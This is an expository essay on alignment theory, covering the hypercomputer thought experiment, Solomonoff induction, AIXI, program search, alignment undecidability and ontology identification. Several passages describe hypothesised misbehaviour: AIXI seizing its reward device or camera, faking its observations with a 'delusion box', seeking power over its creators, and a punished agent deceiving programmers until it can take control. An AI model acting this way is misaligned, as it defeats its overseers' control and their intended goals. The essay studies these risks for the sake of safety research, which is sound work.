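# Building a friendly AI with a hypercomputer: the simplified problem of specifying a human utility function

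## What is the thought experiment, and what does it take for granted?

The thought experiment belongs to AI alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. It assumes that a designer has a computer with unlimited time and memory, and that human values, whatever their details, amount to one fixed rule that scores every possible future. The question is whether the designer could write a program for this computer that would act well by human standards. The assumptions rule out slow hardware, disagreements between people and changes of mind as obstacles. The purpose is to find out what else might prevent the designer from writing the program.

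### The basic terms

A program that meets this standard is a friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose actions are good for humans by their own values. People now mostly say "aligned AI", but much of the early writing on this problem uses the older term. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, a forum post by Gooen and Shovelain from June 2015, uses a slightly different definition, calling an AI friendly if it has values that humans would favour. This definition covers the AI's values but not its competence, so an AI could meet it and still do harm by misjudging a situation. Unlimited computation makes such misjudgements much rarer, so the difference between the two definitions matters less here than elsewhere.

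A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome, or each possible history of the world, a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent prefers. Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will bring about, so they also need a way to choose under uncertainty. The standard one is expected utility. For an action *a*, take each outcome *o*, multiply its utility by its probability given *a*, and add up the results:

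EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a medical AI assigns a utility of 10 to a patient being cured, 6 to a patient staying ill but stable, and 0 to a patient dying. A drug that always stabilises patients has an expected utility of 6, and a drug that cures half of them and kills the other half has an expected utility of 5, so the AI prescribes the first. If the stable outcome had a utility of 4 instead, the AI would prescribe the riskier drug, even though the ranking of the three outcomes is the same. A utility function therefore has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

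The designer in the thought experiment can take for granted that a single function, the human utility function, captures what humans value, though many people doubt that such a function exists. The designer still has to solve value specification, which means stating what an AI should pursue, either directly or through some procedure, precisely enough for a program to use.

### Why theorists remove the limit on computation

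Imagining an impossible machine can help with a practical problem because any program that solves the problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. So if nobody can describe a solution for the unlimited machine, nobody has one for a real machine either, and faster chips alone won't provide it. Theorists use the term "unbounded solution" for a program that would solve the problem if someone could run it, and "unbounded analysis" for the search for such programs.

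The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematics of alignment, chose its research problems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", as the essay *MIRI's Approach* explains. It chose to work on problems that nobody could solve even with brute force, rather than on those that have a known solution in principle and lack only a practical method.

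The usual illustration is chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tells the story in several places, most fully in *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue he first posted in December 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In the 1830s the Mechanical Turk, supposedly a chess-playing automaton, was a sensation. Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly in an 1836 essay that a human player was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. Yudkowsky reproduces the argument in *Mechanical Turk (example)*. Poe reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the last. But "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", he wrote, and the opponent's choices make the sequence even less determined. He concluded that something with a mind must be choosing the moves.

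Poe saw that chess is hard for machines because of the number of branching possibilities, but he missed that a machine working by fixed steps can examine the branches one after another. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how to do this in the first paper on computer chess. The program starts from the current position and lists every legal move, every legal reply, every reply to those, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line ends eventually because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make the game a draw. The program then works backwards, labelling each position. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position the opponent is bound to lose, a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent can win, and a draw otherwise. Once the labels reach the current position, the program can choose a best move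 without any judgment about chess.

Nobody can run this program to the end, since Shannon estimated that there are around 10^120 possible games. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty-seven years after Shannon's paper. That took faster hardware, but also new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move, and much better ways to judge an unfinished position. Yudkowsky grants all of this, but claims that Shannon understood what kind of work a chess program has to do and Poe didn't, so Poe could not even have begun the engineering.

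This seems right as a case for the value of unbounded solutions. MIRI also cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once people had computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory the foundations it had lacked for centuries. MIRI picked these successes with hindsight, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

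Another important difference between chess and the problem of human values is that the rules of chess define checkmate, so Shannon never had to work out what his program was for. A programmer who had never seen the rules for winning might decide that the program should pick the move with the most "ideal goodness", and give ideal goodness a Greek letter. He could write code for the board, the pieces and the display, but he would have no idea how to write the function that computes ideal goodness. Writing U for the human utility function carries the same danger, because the formula looks finished even though U only names something the designer still has to specify.

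### Hypercomputers and very large computers

The word "hypercomputer" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, set out in Yudkowsky's *Hypercomputer* (January 2016), it means an imaginary device that answers some precise question no finite computer could answer, however large. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second itself will stop, then does the opposite. It would loop forever if the prediction were "stops" and stop if the prediction were "loops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

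A halting oracle is a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. It can't solve the halting problem for programs that consult a halting oracle. That would take a stronger oracle, which would have its own version of the same limit, and so on. Yudkowsky thinks it exceptionally unlikely that our universe contains any such device. The term just lets people ask what an impossible program would do if it ran.

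The Arbital dialogue uses the looser sense, an ideal computer that runs any finite computation immediately. Read literally, that machine is already a halting oracle, because a program that gives no answer at once will never give one. Most of the debate needs only a computer so large that nobody has to worry about its size. In *Unphysically large finite computer*, Yudkowsky guesses that clever engineering might get a googol (10^100) computations out of our universe. Performing 10^(10^100) computations would require a way around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. By these figures, even Shannon's exhaustive chess search is too large to run in our universe, though it is finite.

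Yudkowsky regards an infinite machine and an enormous finite one as nearly interchangeable for this kind of theory, though he admits that infinite cases bring mathematical traps. A reader posting as gjm thought the difference more serious, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a republication of the Arbital dialogue. Shannon's perfect chess player needs only finite computation, and Shannon also described a reduced version that could run on the hardware of his day. Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighting every program consistent with the data by its simplicity, needs infinite computation. A sceptic can therefore object that no possible technology could run it, an objection nobody could have made to Shannon's chess player.

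An exchange in the comments under Gooen and Shovelain's post offers a sensible middle course. A commenter posting as jessicat had described MIRI's work as a search for ways to solve friendly AI given a hypercomputer. Another reader protested that this amounts to assuming a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The reply was that the results should hold, in principle, for a very powerful computer too. Roughly, the unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded ones: give a real program more and more resources and its answers should get as close as you like to the ideal answer. On that understanding, jessicat listed the operations that a designer may use:

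- Solomonoff induction
- optimising an arbitrary function, which means finding the input that gives it the highest value
- evaluating an arbitrary probabilistic program, one that makes random choices and so gives each possible result some probability
- finding a proof of a statement, if one exists
- solving an infinite system of equations that certainly has a solution

The qualifier "if one exists" is needed because the search for a proof may never end. A computer with unlimited time can check all possible proofs in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof of the statement if there is one. If there isn't, it will search forever, and knowing that in advance would take a hypercomputer in the strict sense.

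The claim that finite programs can approximate everything on the list needs some care. A program may come ever closer to the right answer without anyone being able to tell how close it is, and some ideals cannot be approximated even in this weak sense. In *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) proved that finite computation cannot approximate AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with exhaustive planning to maximise reward. When two actions are almost equally good, improving estimates may never settle which is better. But they also found that finite computation can approximate agents whose results fall short of AIXI's by no more than a small margin ε, which should be plenty for the designer of a friendly AI.

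### Three versions of the problem

People have posed the problem in several forms, which differ in what the designer receives.

Version A gives the designer unlimited computation and a simple physical goal. In MIRI's example, the designer has a computer the size of Jupiter, with an internet connection and some robotic factories and laboratories, and must program it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take anything apart to get the carbon. Such a machine would be terrible to build, but the example leaves out human values and so isolates the question of whether a designer can get a program to aim at a chosen thing in the outside world at all. MIRI's researchers wrote that they did not know how to write the program.

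In version B, the central one, the designer has unlimited computation and may assume that a fixed human utility function exists, but has to write the function down or write a procedure that finds it. As an example of what MIRI wanted, jessicat gave a procedure in which the AI models a human operator and infers the operator's values from behaviour. MIRI had no solution even with a black box that could solve any induction problem, so jessicat saw no sense in also requiring that those problems be easy enough for a real computer.

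Unlimited computation alone doesn't solve version B. The designer can generate every computable utility function, and if the human one is computable, it will be among them, but the designer still needs a way to recognise it. Someone trying every combination on a safe knows when to stop because the door opens. The designer has no such signal without first writing a test for the right utility function, and writing that test is the original problem again.

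Version C reverses this setup. The designer has the hypercomputer only temporarily and can run any code on it, then copy one terabyte of the results to an ordinary computer powerful enough to run an efficient superintelligence. The designer receives a finished, usable human utility function only after the hypercomputer is gone. The designer must therefore prepare everything else without knowing the function, so version C tests how much work remains when the specification is provided.

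### What the idealisation removes and what it keeps

The thought experiment first removes limits on computation and time. The program may need more steps than the universe has room for, and it doesn't matter what others are building in the meantime, though in reality that matters a lot. Gooen and Shovelain's post is about a race in which research on general AI might reach its goal before research on friendly AI does. In one of their made-up examples, friendly AI research has ten times as far to go.

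The thought experiment also removes imperfect prediction, except where the data are insufficient. Unlimited computation extracts everything the data contain, but it adds no data. If two accounts of what a person wants fit every observation equally well, no amount of computation will make the observations favour one over the other.

The designer may assume a single fixed utility function, which removes the problems of changing values and conflicts between people. This assumption differs in kind from the assumption of unlimited computing power. Real computers get closer to the unlimited one as they grow, at least for the operations on jessicat's list, but no similar process brings real people closer to having a fixed utility function. If nothing in people fits that description, a solution to version B may not apply to them.

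In MIRI's deliberately crude outline, any program that acts in a complicated world must model that world, predict what would happen under various plans, and rank the predicted outcomes. The ranking requires a utility function, which someone still has to specify however much computing power is available. If the function refers to diamonds or people, the program must also find them in its own model of the world, a task called ontology identification.

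The designer also still faces the problem that a powerful search follows its instructions literally. MIRI cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors a human engineer would have relied on. The design would have been useless with no computer nearby, and a simulated test would have missed the problem unless the experimenters had thought to simulate radio waves. They could at least look at the finished circuit and see what had happened, but the designer with the hypercomputer has to find such mistakes on paper because nobody can run the program.

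## What would unlimited computation solve?

Theorists have solutions that use unlimited computation to predict what a plan would lead to and to choose among plans. The designer still has to supply the standard for choosing.

Exhaustive search works for Go and backgammon as it does for chess. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting a nephew seem difficult even with infinite computation. These tasks don't come with a complete list of rules, so a program has to learn how its surroundings work before it can search.

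### Predicting with every possible program

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, handles the learning. Imagine a predictor that reads a string of bits, such as the output of a camera, and has to give probabilities for the next bit. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the string and works like this:

1. Give each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
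2. Discard every program whose output doesn't begin with the bits that have arrived so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and do the same for those that print 1 next. The two totals give the odds.
4. Read the actual next bit and return to step 2.

Suppose the string so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. (In reality infinitely many would, and most would be longer.) "Print 01 forever" takes 10 bits, and "print 01 four times, then print 1 forever" takes 15. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−15), so the shorter program counts 32 times as much, and the predictor gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and all later predictions come from the longer one. The predictor gives simpler programs more weight but keeps every program that still fits the data.

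The starting probabilities are the universal prior. It gives a string *x* the probability

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*)), summing over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

and the probability that bit *b* comes next is M(*xb*) / M(*x*), as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out. The weights have a simple origin, which Hutter (2000) explains in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Feed fair coin flips to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and M(*x*) is the chance that its output begins with *x*. Ten flips spell out a particular ten-bit program with probability 2^(−10). For the weights to total no more than 1, no program may be the opening part of another.

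A program's length depends on the programming language. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate this with a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit writes the carrot as 0, the apple as 10 and the orange as 11, which gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A code with one symbol for each object gives them 1/3 each. The choice of language has a limited effect on Solomonoff induction, because any universal language can imitate any other using a translation program. If the translators in both directions take at most 1,000 bits, switching languages changes M(*x*) by a factor of at most 2^1000. That factor is enormous, but it doesn't grow with the length of the string, so enough data will outweigh it. The choice of language continues to matter only for questions that the data never settle.

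The method works whenever some computable process, random or not, generates the data. If a predictor given the process would make *E* errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about *E* plus some multiple of √*E*, a bound that Leike and Hutter quote from earlier work. The designer can therefore get good forecasts without understanding physics or psychology, unless some short programs contain agents that try to manipulate the predictions.

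### Planning with AIXI

AIXI extends the method to an agent whose actions affect what it sees. Hutter divides the agent's life into cycles numbered from 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. In a chess game the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

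aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−length(q))

The brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The line is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2^(−length(q)) is the universal prior with actions added. Each *q* is a program that stands for the agent's entire environment, and the sum includes every *q* that would answer the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards under consideration.
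- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.
- Σ(oₘrₘ) averages over everything the agent might observe and receive in its last cycle, and max(aₘ) picks the last action with the best average.
- The dots stand for the same pair of operations in every cycle between now and then. They follow the order of time, so each later action can depend on what the agent has learned by that point.
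- arg max(aₖ) returns the present action that leads to the highest expected total.

Shannon's chess program alternates in the same way between the player's best move and the opponent's best reply. AIXI averages over the possible replies instead of taking the best one, because the environment generally isn't an adversary.

Suppose one cycle remains and two environment programs fit everything the agent has seen. Only the left button gives a reward in the 10-bit program, a reward of 1, and only the right button does in the 12-bit program, a reward of 3. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, and AIXI presses the left. If the right button's reward were 5, its expected reward would be 1 and AIXI would press it instead.

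In his Arbital article on AIXI, Yudkowsky (2015) thinks that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve every ordinary problem that a human or even an intergalactic civilisation could solve. Experiments give the design some support, but only on small problems. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The theory of planning is less complete than the theory of prediction, and Hutter wrote in 2009 that AIXI still lacked a convincing notion of optimality and had much weaker convergence results. Still, AIXI is a complete definition of an agent that learns and plans, and no one has a comparably complete definition of human values.

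### The slot that stays empty

The AIXI equation includes a term for rewards but doesn't specify what should be rewarded. Hutter claimed that his theory solves all the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" computational ones. This claim is too strong for friendly AI, for reasons his own paper suggests. He notes that unlimited computation doesn't make driving a car trivial, because defining good driving is already a challenge. He also grants that, except in special cases, we don't know the utility function in advance.

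AIXI receives its rewards from outside, so somebody has to build a device or appoint a person to send them. An agent rewarded for good driving has a reason to seize the device that sends the rewards if it can. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. They take this as a reason to study agents whose goals the designer can set directly.

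*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) had already replaced the rewards with a utility function over histories. A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and U(history) replaces [rₖ + … + rₘ] in the equation. The agent scores each predicted history with a function in its own program instead of receiving rewards from outside. A forum writer called Anja proposed much the same change in *Universal agents and utility functions*, and one reader replied, "If only the problem was that easy." Dewey's change gives the designer a place to put the human utility function, but the designer still has to supply it.

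The history also contains only what reaches the agent. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, so it would feed itself pleasant input if it could. A utility function that rewards the sight of happy people has the same weakness, because observations are also input. A utility function that depends on what is actually happening to people would have to refer to things in the agent's model of the world, which raises the problem of ontology identification.

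Even with unlimited computation, some utility functions would not work. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under a few assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if the utility function is unbounded. Roughly, each extra bit halves a program's weight, but a few extra bits can be enough to describe a world that is astronomically better or worse. The utilities therefore grow faster than the weights shrink, and the sum does not converge.

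Wyeth and Hutter proved that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. In their example of a discontinuous utility function with no best policy, an agent earns 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at time *t*, so pressing at time 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at time 100 earns 0.99. The agent can always earn more by waiting another step, but it earns nothing if it waits forever.

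The designer also has to decide how to interpret a history that stops. Some programs in the mixture print for a while and then print nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them all out. One interpretation is that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing output as ignorance about what comes next, and assuming the worst possible continuation.

The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other either gives a reward of 2 or ends the interaction, with equal probability. The reward in cycle *t* counts for 1/2^*t*. If no reward follows the end, always playing safe is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3. If the agent instead receives the lowest possible reward in every cycle after the end, which is 1 in this environment, gambling is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.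 Even with unlimited computing power, the designer would still have to decide which reading to build in.

### Searching for the program directly

The designer might skip the theory and have the machine look for a friendly program. A program of up to 100 megabytes is a string of at most 800 million bits, so there are about 10^(240 million) candidates. An unlimited machine can test them all and return one that passes. Asking for a short program makes the search less likely to return one that merely stores the answers to the test.

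This would work extremely well for many tasks. The designer could get an image classifier by supplying labelled photographs and a minimum score. They could get a Go player by coding the rules of Go and having the candidates play one another, without records of human games. Cold fusion would take more work, since the designer would first have to write an accurate physics simulator.

A test for friendliness has to separate the programs that are good for people from all the others. A list of questions can't do this, because if the designer specifies the right action in 1,000 situations, a huge number of candidates will pass, and between them they will take almost every possible action in situation 1,001. A simulated world would be better, because the designer could see the results of a candidate's actions. But the test would then need a rule for deciding which outcomes pass, and that rule is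 the utility function the designer still has to specify.

An exhaustive search also makes flaws in the test more dangerous. Among 10^(240 million) candidates, some will almost certainly exploit any bug in the simulator or the scoring code, and a candidate that does so may need fewer bits than a friendly one.

Some candidates never finish running. An ordinary machine with unlimited time can still find a passing program, if there is one, by running all the candidates in parallel, one step of each in turn. But it can't always tell whether that program is the shortest, because a shorter one that is still running might later pass.

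### A friendly program may exist without anyone being able to find it

A counting argument answers much of the doubt that an aligned superintelligence is possible even in principle. An agent that lives for three cycles, with two possible actions and two possible observations in each, might have to act in seven situations: one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each situation, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies. Given a utility function and a probability for each outcome, every policy has an expected utility, and at least one has the highest.

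A real machine with finite sensors, a finite set of actions and a finite working life has a vast but finite number of policies. A program can store any of them as a table. So at least one program that could run the machine scores as high on the human utility function as any other.

This program might not be a friendly AI. If every policy in which the machine does anything ambitious ends badly, the best policy is to leave it idle, which makes it harmless but not highly capable. The argument must therefore also assume that at least one capable policy turns out well. That seems likely to me, because a machine that can do more than people can also do the helpful things people already do, but only in the weak sense that nobody has given a good reason to deny it.

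The argument also works for any utility function. The same 128 policies include the best one for making diamond and the best one for making people miserable, and the proof is the same for both. The argument therefore can't help the designer pick out the friendly program.

### What a true hypercomputer adds

Program search would be safer if the designer could check the winning candidate before running it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show that no ordinary program can do this for every candidate. They assume that someone has written a judge, a program that looks at an AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. A verifier would have to read the code of any AI and determine whether the judge would approve its output on every input.

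The proof follows Turing's argument about the halting problem. If such a verifier existed, someone could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and then behaves contrary to the verdict. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is an application of Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any behavioral property that some programs have and others lack.

The result covers arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out proving that a program designed with a proof in mind is safe. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems out of parts with proven properties. If an AI always halts and its inputs are *L* bits long, the designer can also check all 2^*L* inputs. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), adds a method that needs less computation, which is to run the judge on every output and substitute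 a harmless approved output whenever the judge rejects one. Program search has no such protection, because it can return the arbitrary code that Rice's theorem covers.

A halting oracle makes some of these checks possible. The logical form of the property determines how strong an oracle the designer needs. Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is". Suppose the judge and the AI are both ordinary programs, and the judge always halts.

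To check that the AI never gives a rejected output, the designer writes a program that runs the AI on every input for every number of steps and stops if it finds a rejected output. The designer then asks the oracle a single question, whether this program will ever stop. If it won't, the AI never gives a rejected output. An AI that runs forever without producing anything would also pass this check.

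Checking that the AI finishes with an approved output on every input is harder. The oracle can check any single input, but there are infinitely many, so the designer would need to search for one on which the AI fails, using the oracle at every step. Whether this search ever stops is a halting question about a program that uses a halting oracle, so answering it takes a stronger oracle. Giving the AI a deadline removes the difficulty, because the search can then detect a failure by running the AI for a finite number of steps, without using the oracle.

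| Property of the AI program | Oracle that can always decide it |
|---|---|
| Approved output on one given input | Halting oracle |
| Approved output on every input up to a fixed length | Halting oracle |
| No rejected output on any input | Halting oracle |
| Approved output on every input, within a time limit set in advance for each | Halting oracle |
| Approved output on every input, with no time limit | Stronger oracle, for programs that use a halting oracle |
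| Rejected outputs on only finitely many inputs | The same stronger oracle |

Leike and Hutter show that a halting oracle is enough for agents that come within a small margin of AIXI, and that the stronger oracle is enough for exact AIXI if the designer uses the definition of long-run value the paper recommends.

In version B of the thought experiment, the friendly AI runs on the hypercomputer, so it can use the same oracle that the designer uses to check it. The contradiction that ruled out an ordinary verifier therefore applies again, and a general check would need a stronger oracle than the AI has. Version C avoids this problem because the finished AI runs on an ordinary computer, and the designer can check it while the hypercomputer is still available.

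None of these checks can begin until the judge is defined, and Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. An oracle can't determine whether the judge is a good one. If the designer supplied a judge that approved of everything, the stronger oracle would certify any program that halts on every input, including one that plans to kill everyone.

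## If the right utility function were handed over, would the rest be easy?

Nobody has specified a human utility function, so theorists have studied the problem using a goal that is easy to write down. In Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser thought experiment, the AI's only goal is to make as much diamond as physically possible. The designer still has to settle some details, such as whether to count the carbon atoms in diamond on one date or add up the time each atom spends in diamond, but doesn't have to say what makes a life go well. Any obstacles that remain would therefore probably also face a designer who had the human utility function.

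### An agent that can fake its observations

Rewarding AIXI whenever a camera shows diamond won't work, because AIXI can optimise only its own input. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that AIXI would take control of the camera and show itself pictures of diamond.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this worry formally. In the model, a program called the "delusion box" can change observations from the world before they reach the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. An agent that gets its reward along with its observations can set the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

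The agent doesn't know from the start that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × *r* + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

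P > 1/(2 − *r*)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists before it will use it. If honest work earns 0.9, it has to be 91% sure. Exploring a world that contains a box can bring this probability as close to 1 as necessary, so the agent ends up using the box unless honest work earns the maximum.

A goal defined over observations does no better, because the agent can program the box to produce whatever observations count as success. For example, an agent that scores points for correct predictions will make its own input easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that tries to learn as much as possible avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn nothing there, but such an agent is little help to a designer who wants diamonds. Punishing the agent for tampering isn't much better. Soares and Fallenstein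 (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, expect that a punished agent would deceive and placate its programmers until it was strong enough to take control anyway.

### Scoring the model instead of the camera

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a better answer, in which the agent first learns a model of its environment and the utility function then scores the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compares this with his feelings about his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cares about their happiness. Watching a film on television changes what he sees without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

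Let *h* be the agent's history of actions and observations, *q* the most probable model given that history, and *z* a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. The utility of the history is

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u(*h*, *z*), summing over every *z*

In rough outline, Hibbard's first example is a world with three on-off switches. The agent has displays for two of them, never sees the third, and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third switch's position. The hidden switch always copies the position that one of the visible switches had a step earlier, and that visible switch follows a fixed rule 99% of the time. The agent can also write anything on both displays, which serves as its delusion box.

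Writing on the displays gains the agent nothing, because its utility depends on the hidden switch, and it costs the agent information. If the agent leaves the displays alone, it can read the visible switch and know where the hidden one will be next. If it fakes them, its first guess is still certain and its second is right 99% of the time, but the accuracy of later guesses falls towards 50% as the rule breaks without the agent noticing. Hibbard proves that the agent in this example leaves the box alone, but he doesn't extend the proof to any broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer has an incentive to keep watching. Such an agent would have no reason to fake its observations either, so this seems a minor gap.

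The more serious limitation is that the utility function depends on the model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply, and unlimited computation makes inaccurate models less likely. But even a perfectly accurate model doesn't help the designer if the utility function can't identify what in the model represents diamond.

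In the switch example, the designer defines the goal using "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits that description. The agent would have failed if none or several had fit. Hibbard grants that a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a model-based utility function, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write something like "1 when John Smith is healthy". He also assumes an algorithm that finds John Smith and his health in whatever model the agent has learned, and that kind of algorithm is the missing part of the diamond maximiser.

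### Finding diamond in the model

This is the problem of ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a description of the world refers to, such as atoms, or people and money. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the goal and the agent's model may use different ontologies.

AIXI is the hardest case, because its models are arbitrary programs. The designer knows that a program's output predicts what the camera will show. The program may also contain a complete account of every atom in the room, but the designer has no general way to find it. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which the best predictor simulates another universe where an advanced civilisation has evolved and works out what AIXI's camera will show. To count the diamonds in our world, a utility function would have to find the civilisation inside the program and decode its thoughts, which would work only if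 someone there had already counted the diamonds.

The designer could avoid this by allowing only models in a known format. Arbital gives a hypothetical example in which programmers who know the physics of about 1900 build an agent called AIXI-atomic. Every model it considers is a universe of classical atoms, each with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the 6s bound to exactly four other 6s. To keep the example simple, the programmers also supply a rule that converts any arrangement of atoms into a camera image.

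AIXI-atomic then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't conclude, as a physicist would, that atoms have parts, because none of its models contains parts of atoms. The simplest model that fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the camera. AIXI-atomic will try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that imaginary computer. Its utility function treats the diamonds in our world as only data in a simulation, and nobody can predict what it would do to them.

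Adding quantum models to the list isn't enough. Suppose AIXI-atomic gives them a total probability of 99.9999%, but its utility function, which identifies carbon by looking for 6s, finds none in them and returns 0 every time. These models add 0 to the expected utility of every action, so the agent's choice depends entirely on the models that share the remaining 0.0001%, just as it would if the agent considered quantum models impossible.

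Today's programmers could start from quantum physics, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental. A practical AI would have trouble much sooner, because it would represent an aeroplane in terms of wings and a chemical reaction in terms of atoms, and any change in how it stores these descriptions could break a utility function that depends on the old format. The designer in version A can ignore this second difficulty because an unlimited machine doesn't need simplified descriptions. The difficulty returns in version C because the finished AI has to run on an ordinary computer.

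### Translating the goal

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to write the missing procedure. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states, where each action leads to a new state with some probability and each state produces a sensor reading with some probability. The agent has a utility for every state of its old model and now believes a new one.

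His method looks for two translations, one from new states to old and one from old to new. Each may answer with probabilities, such as a 50% chance of one old state and a 50% chance of another. To test a pair of translations, the program does the following:

1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back and measure how far it is from the new model's own prediction.

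The program makes the same comparison in the other direction and also compares the sensor readings. It measures the differences with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The program adjusts both translations to make the total divergence as small as possible. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

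De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The new right end therefore has a utility of 1 and all the other squares have 0, which is what most people would expect.

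The middle square would have mattered if the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square. The translation would then have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new middle square a utility of about 0.5. That may be the right value for the middle square, but nothing in the original goal implies it.

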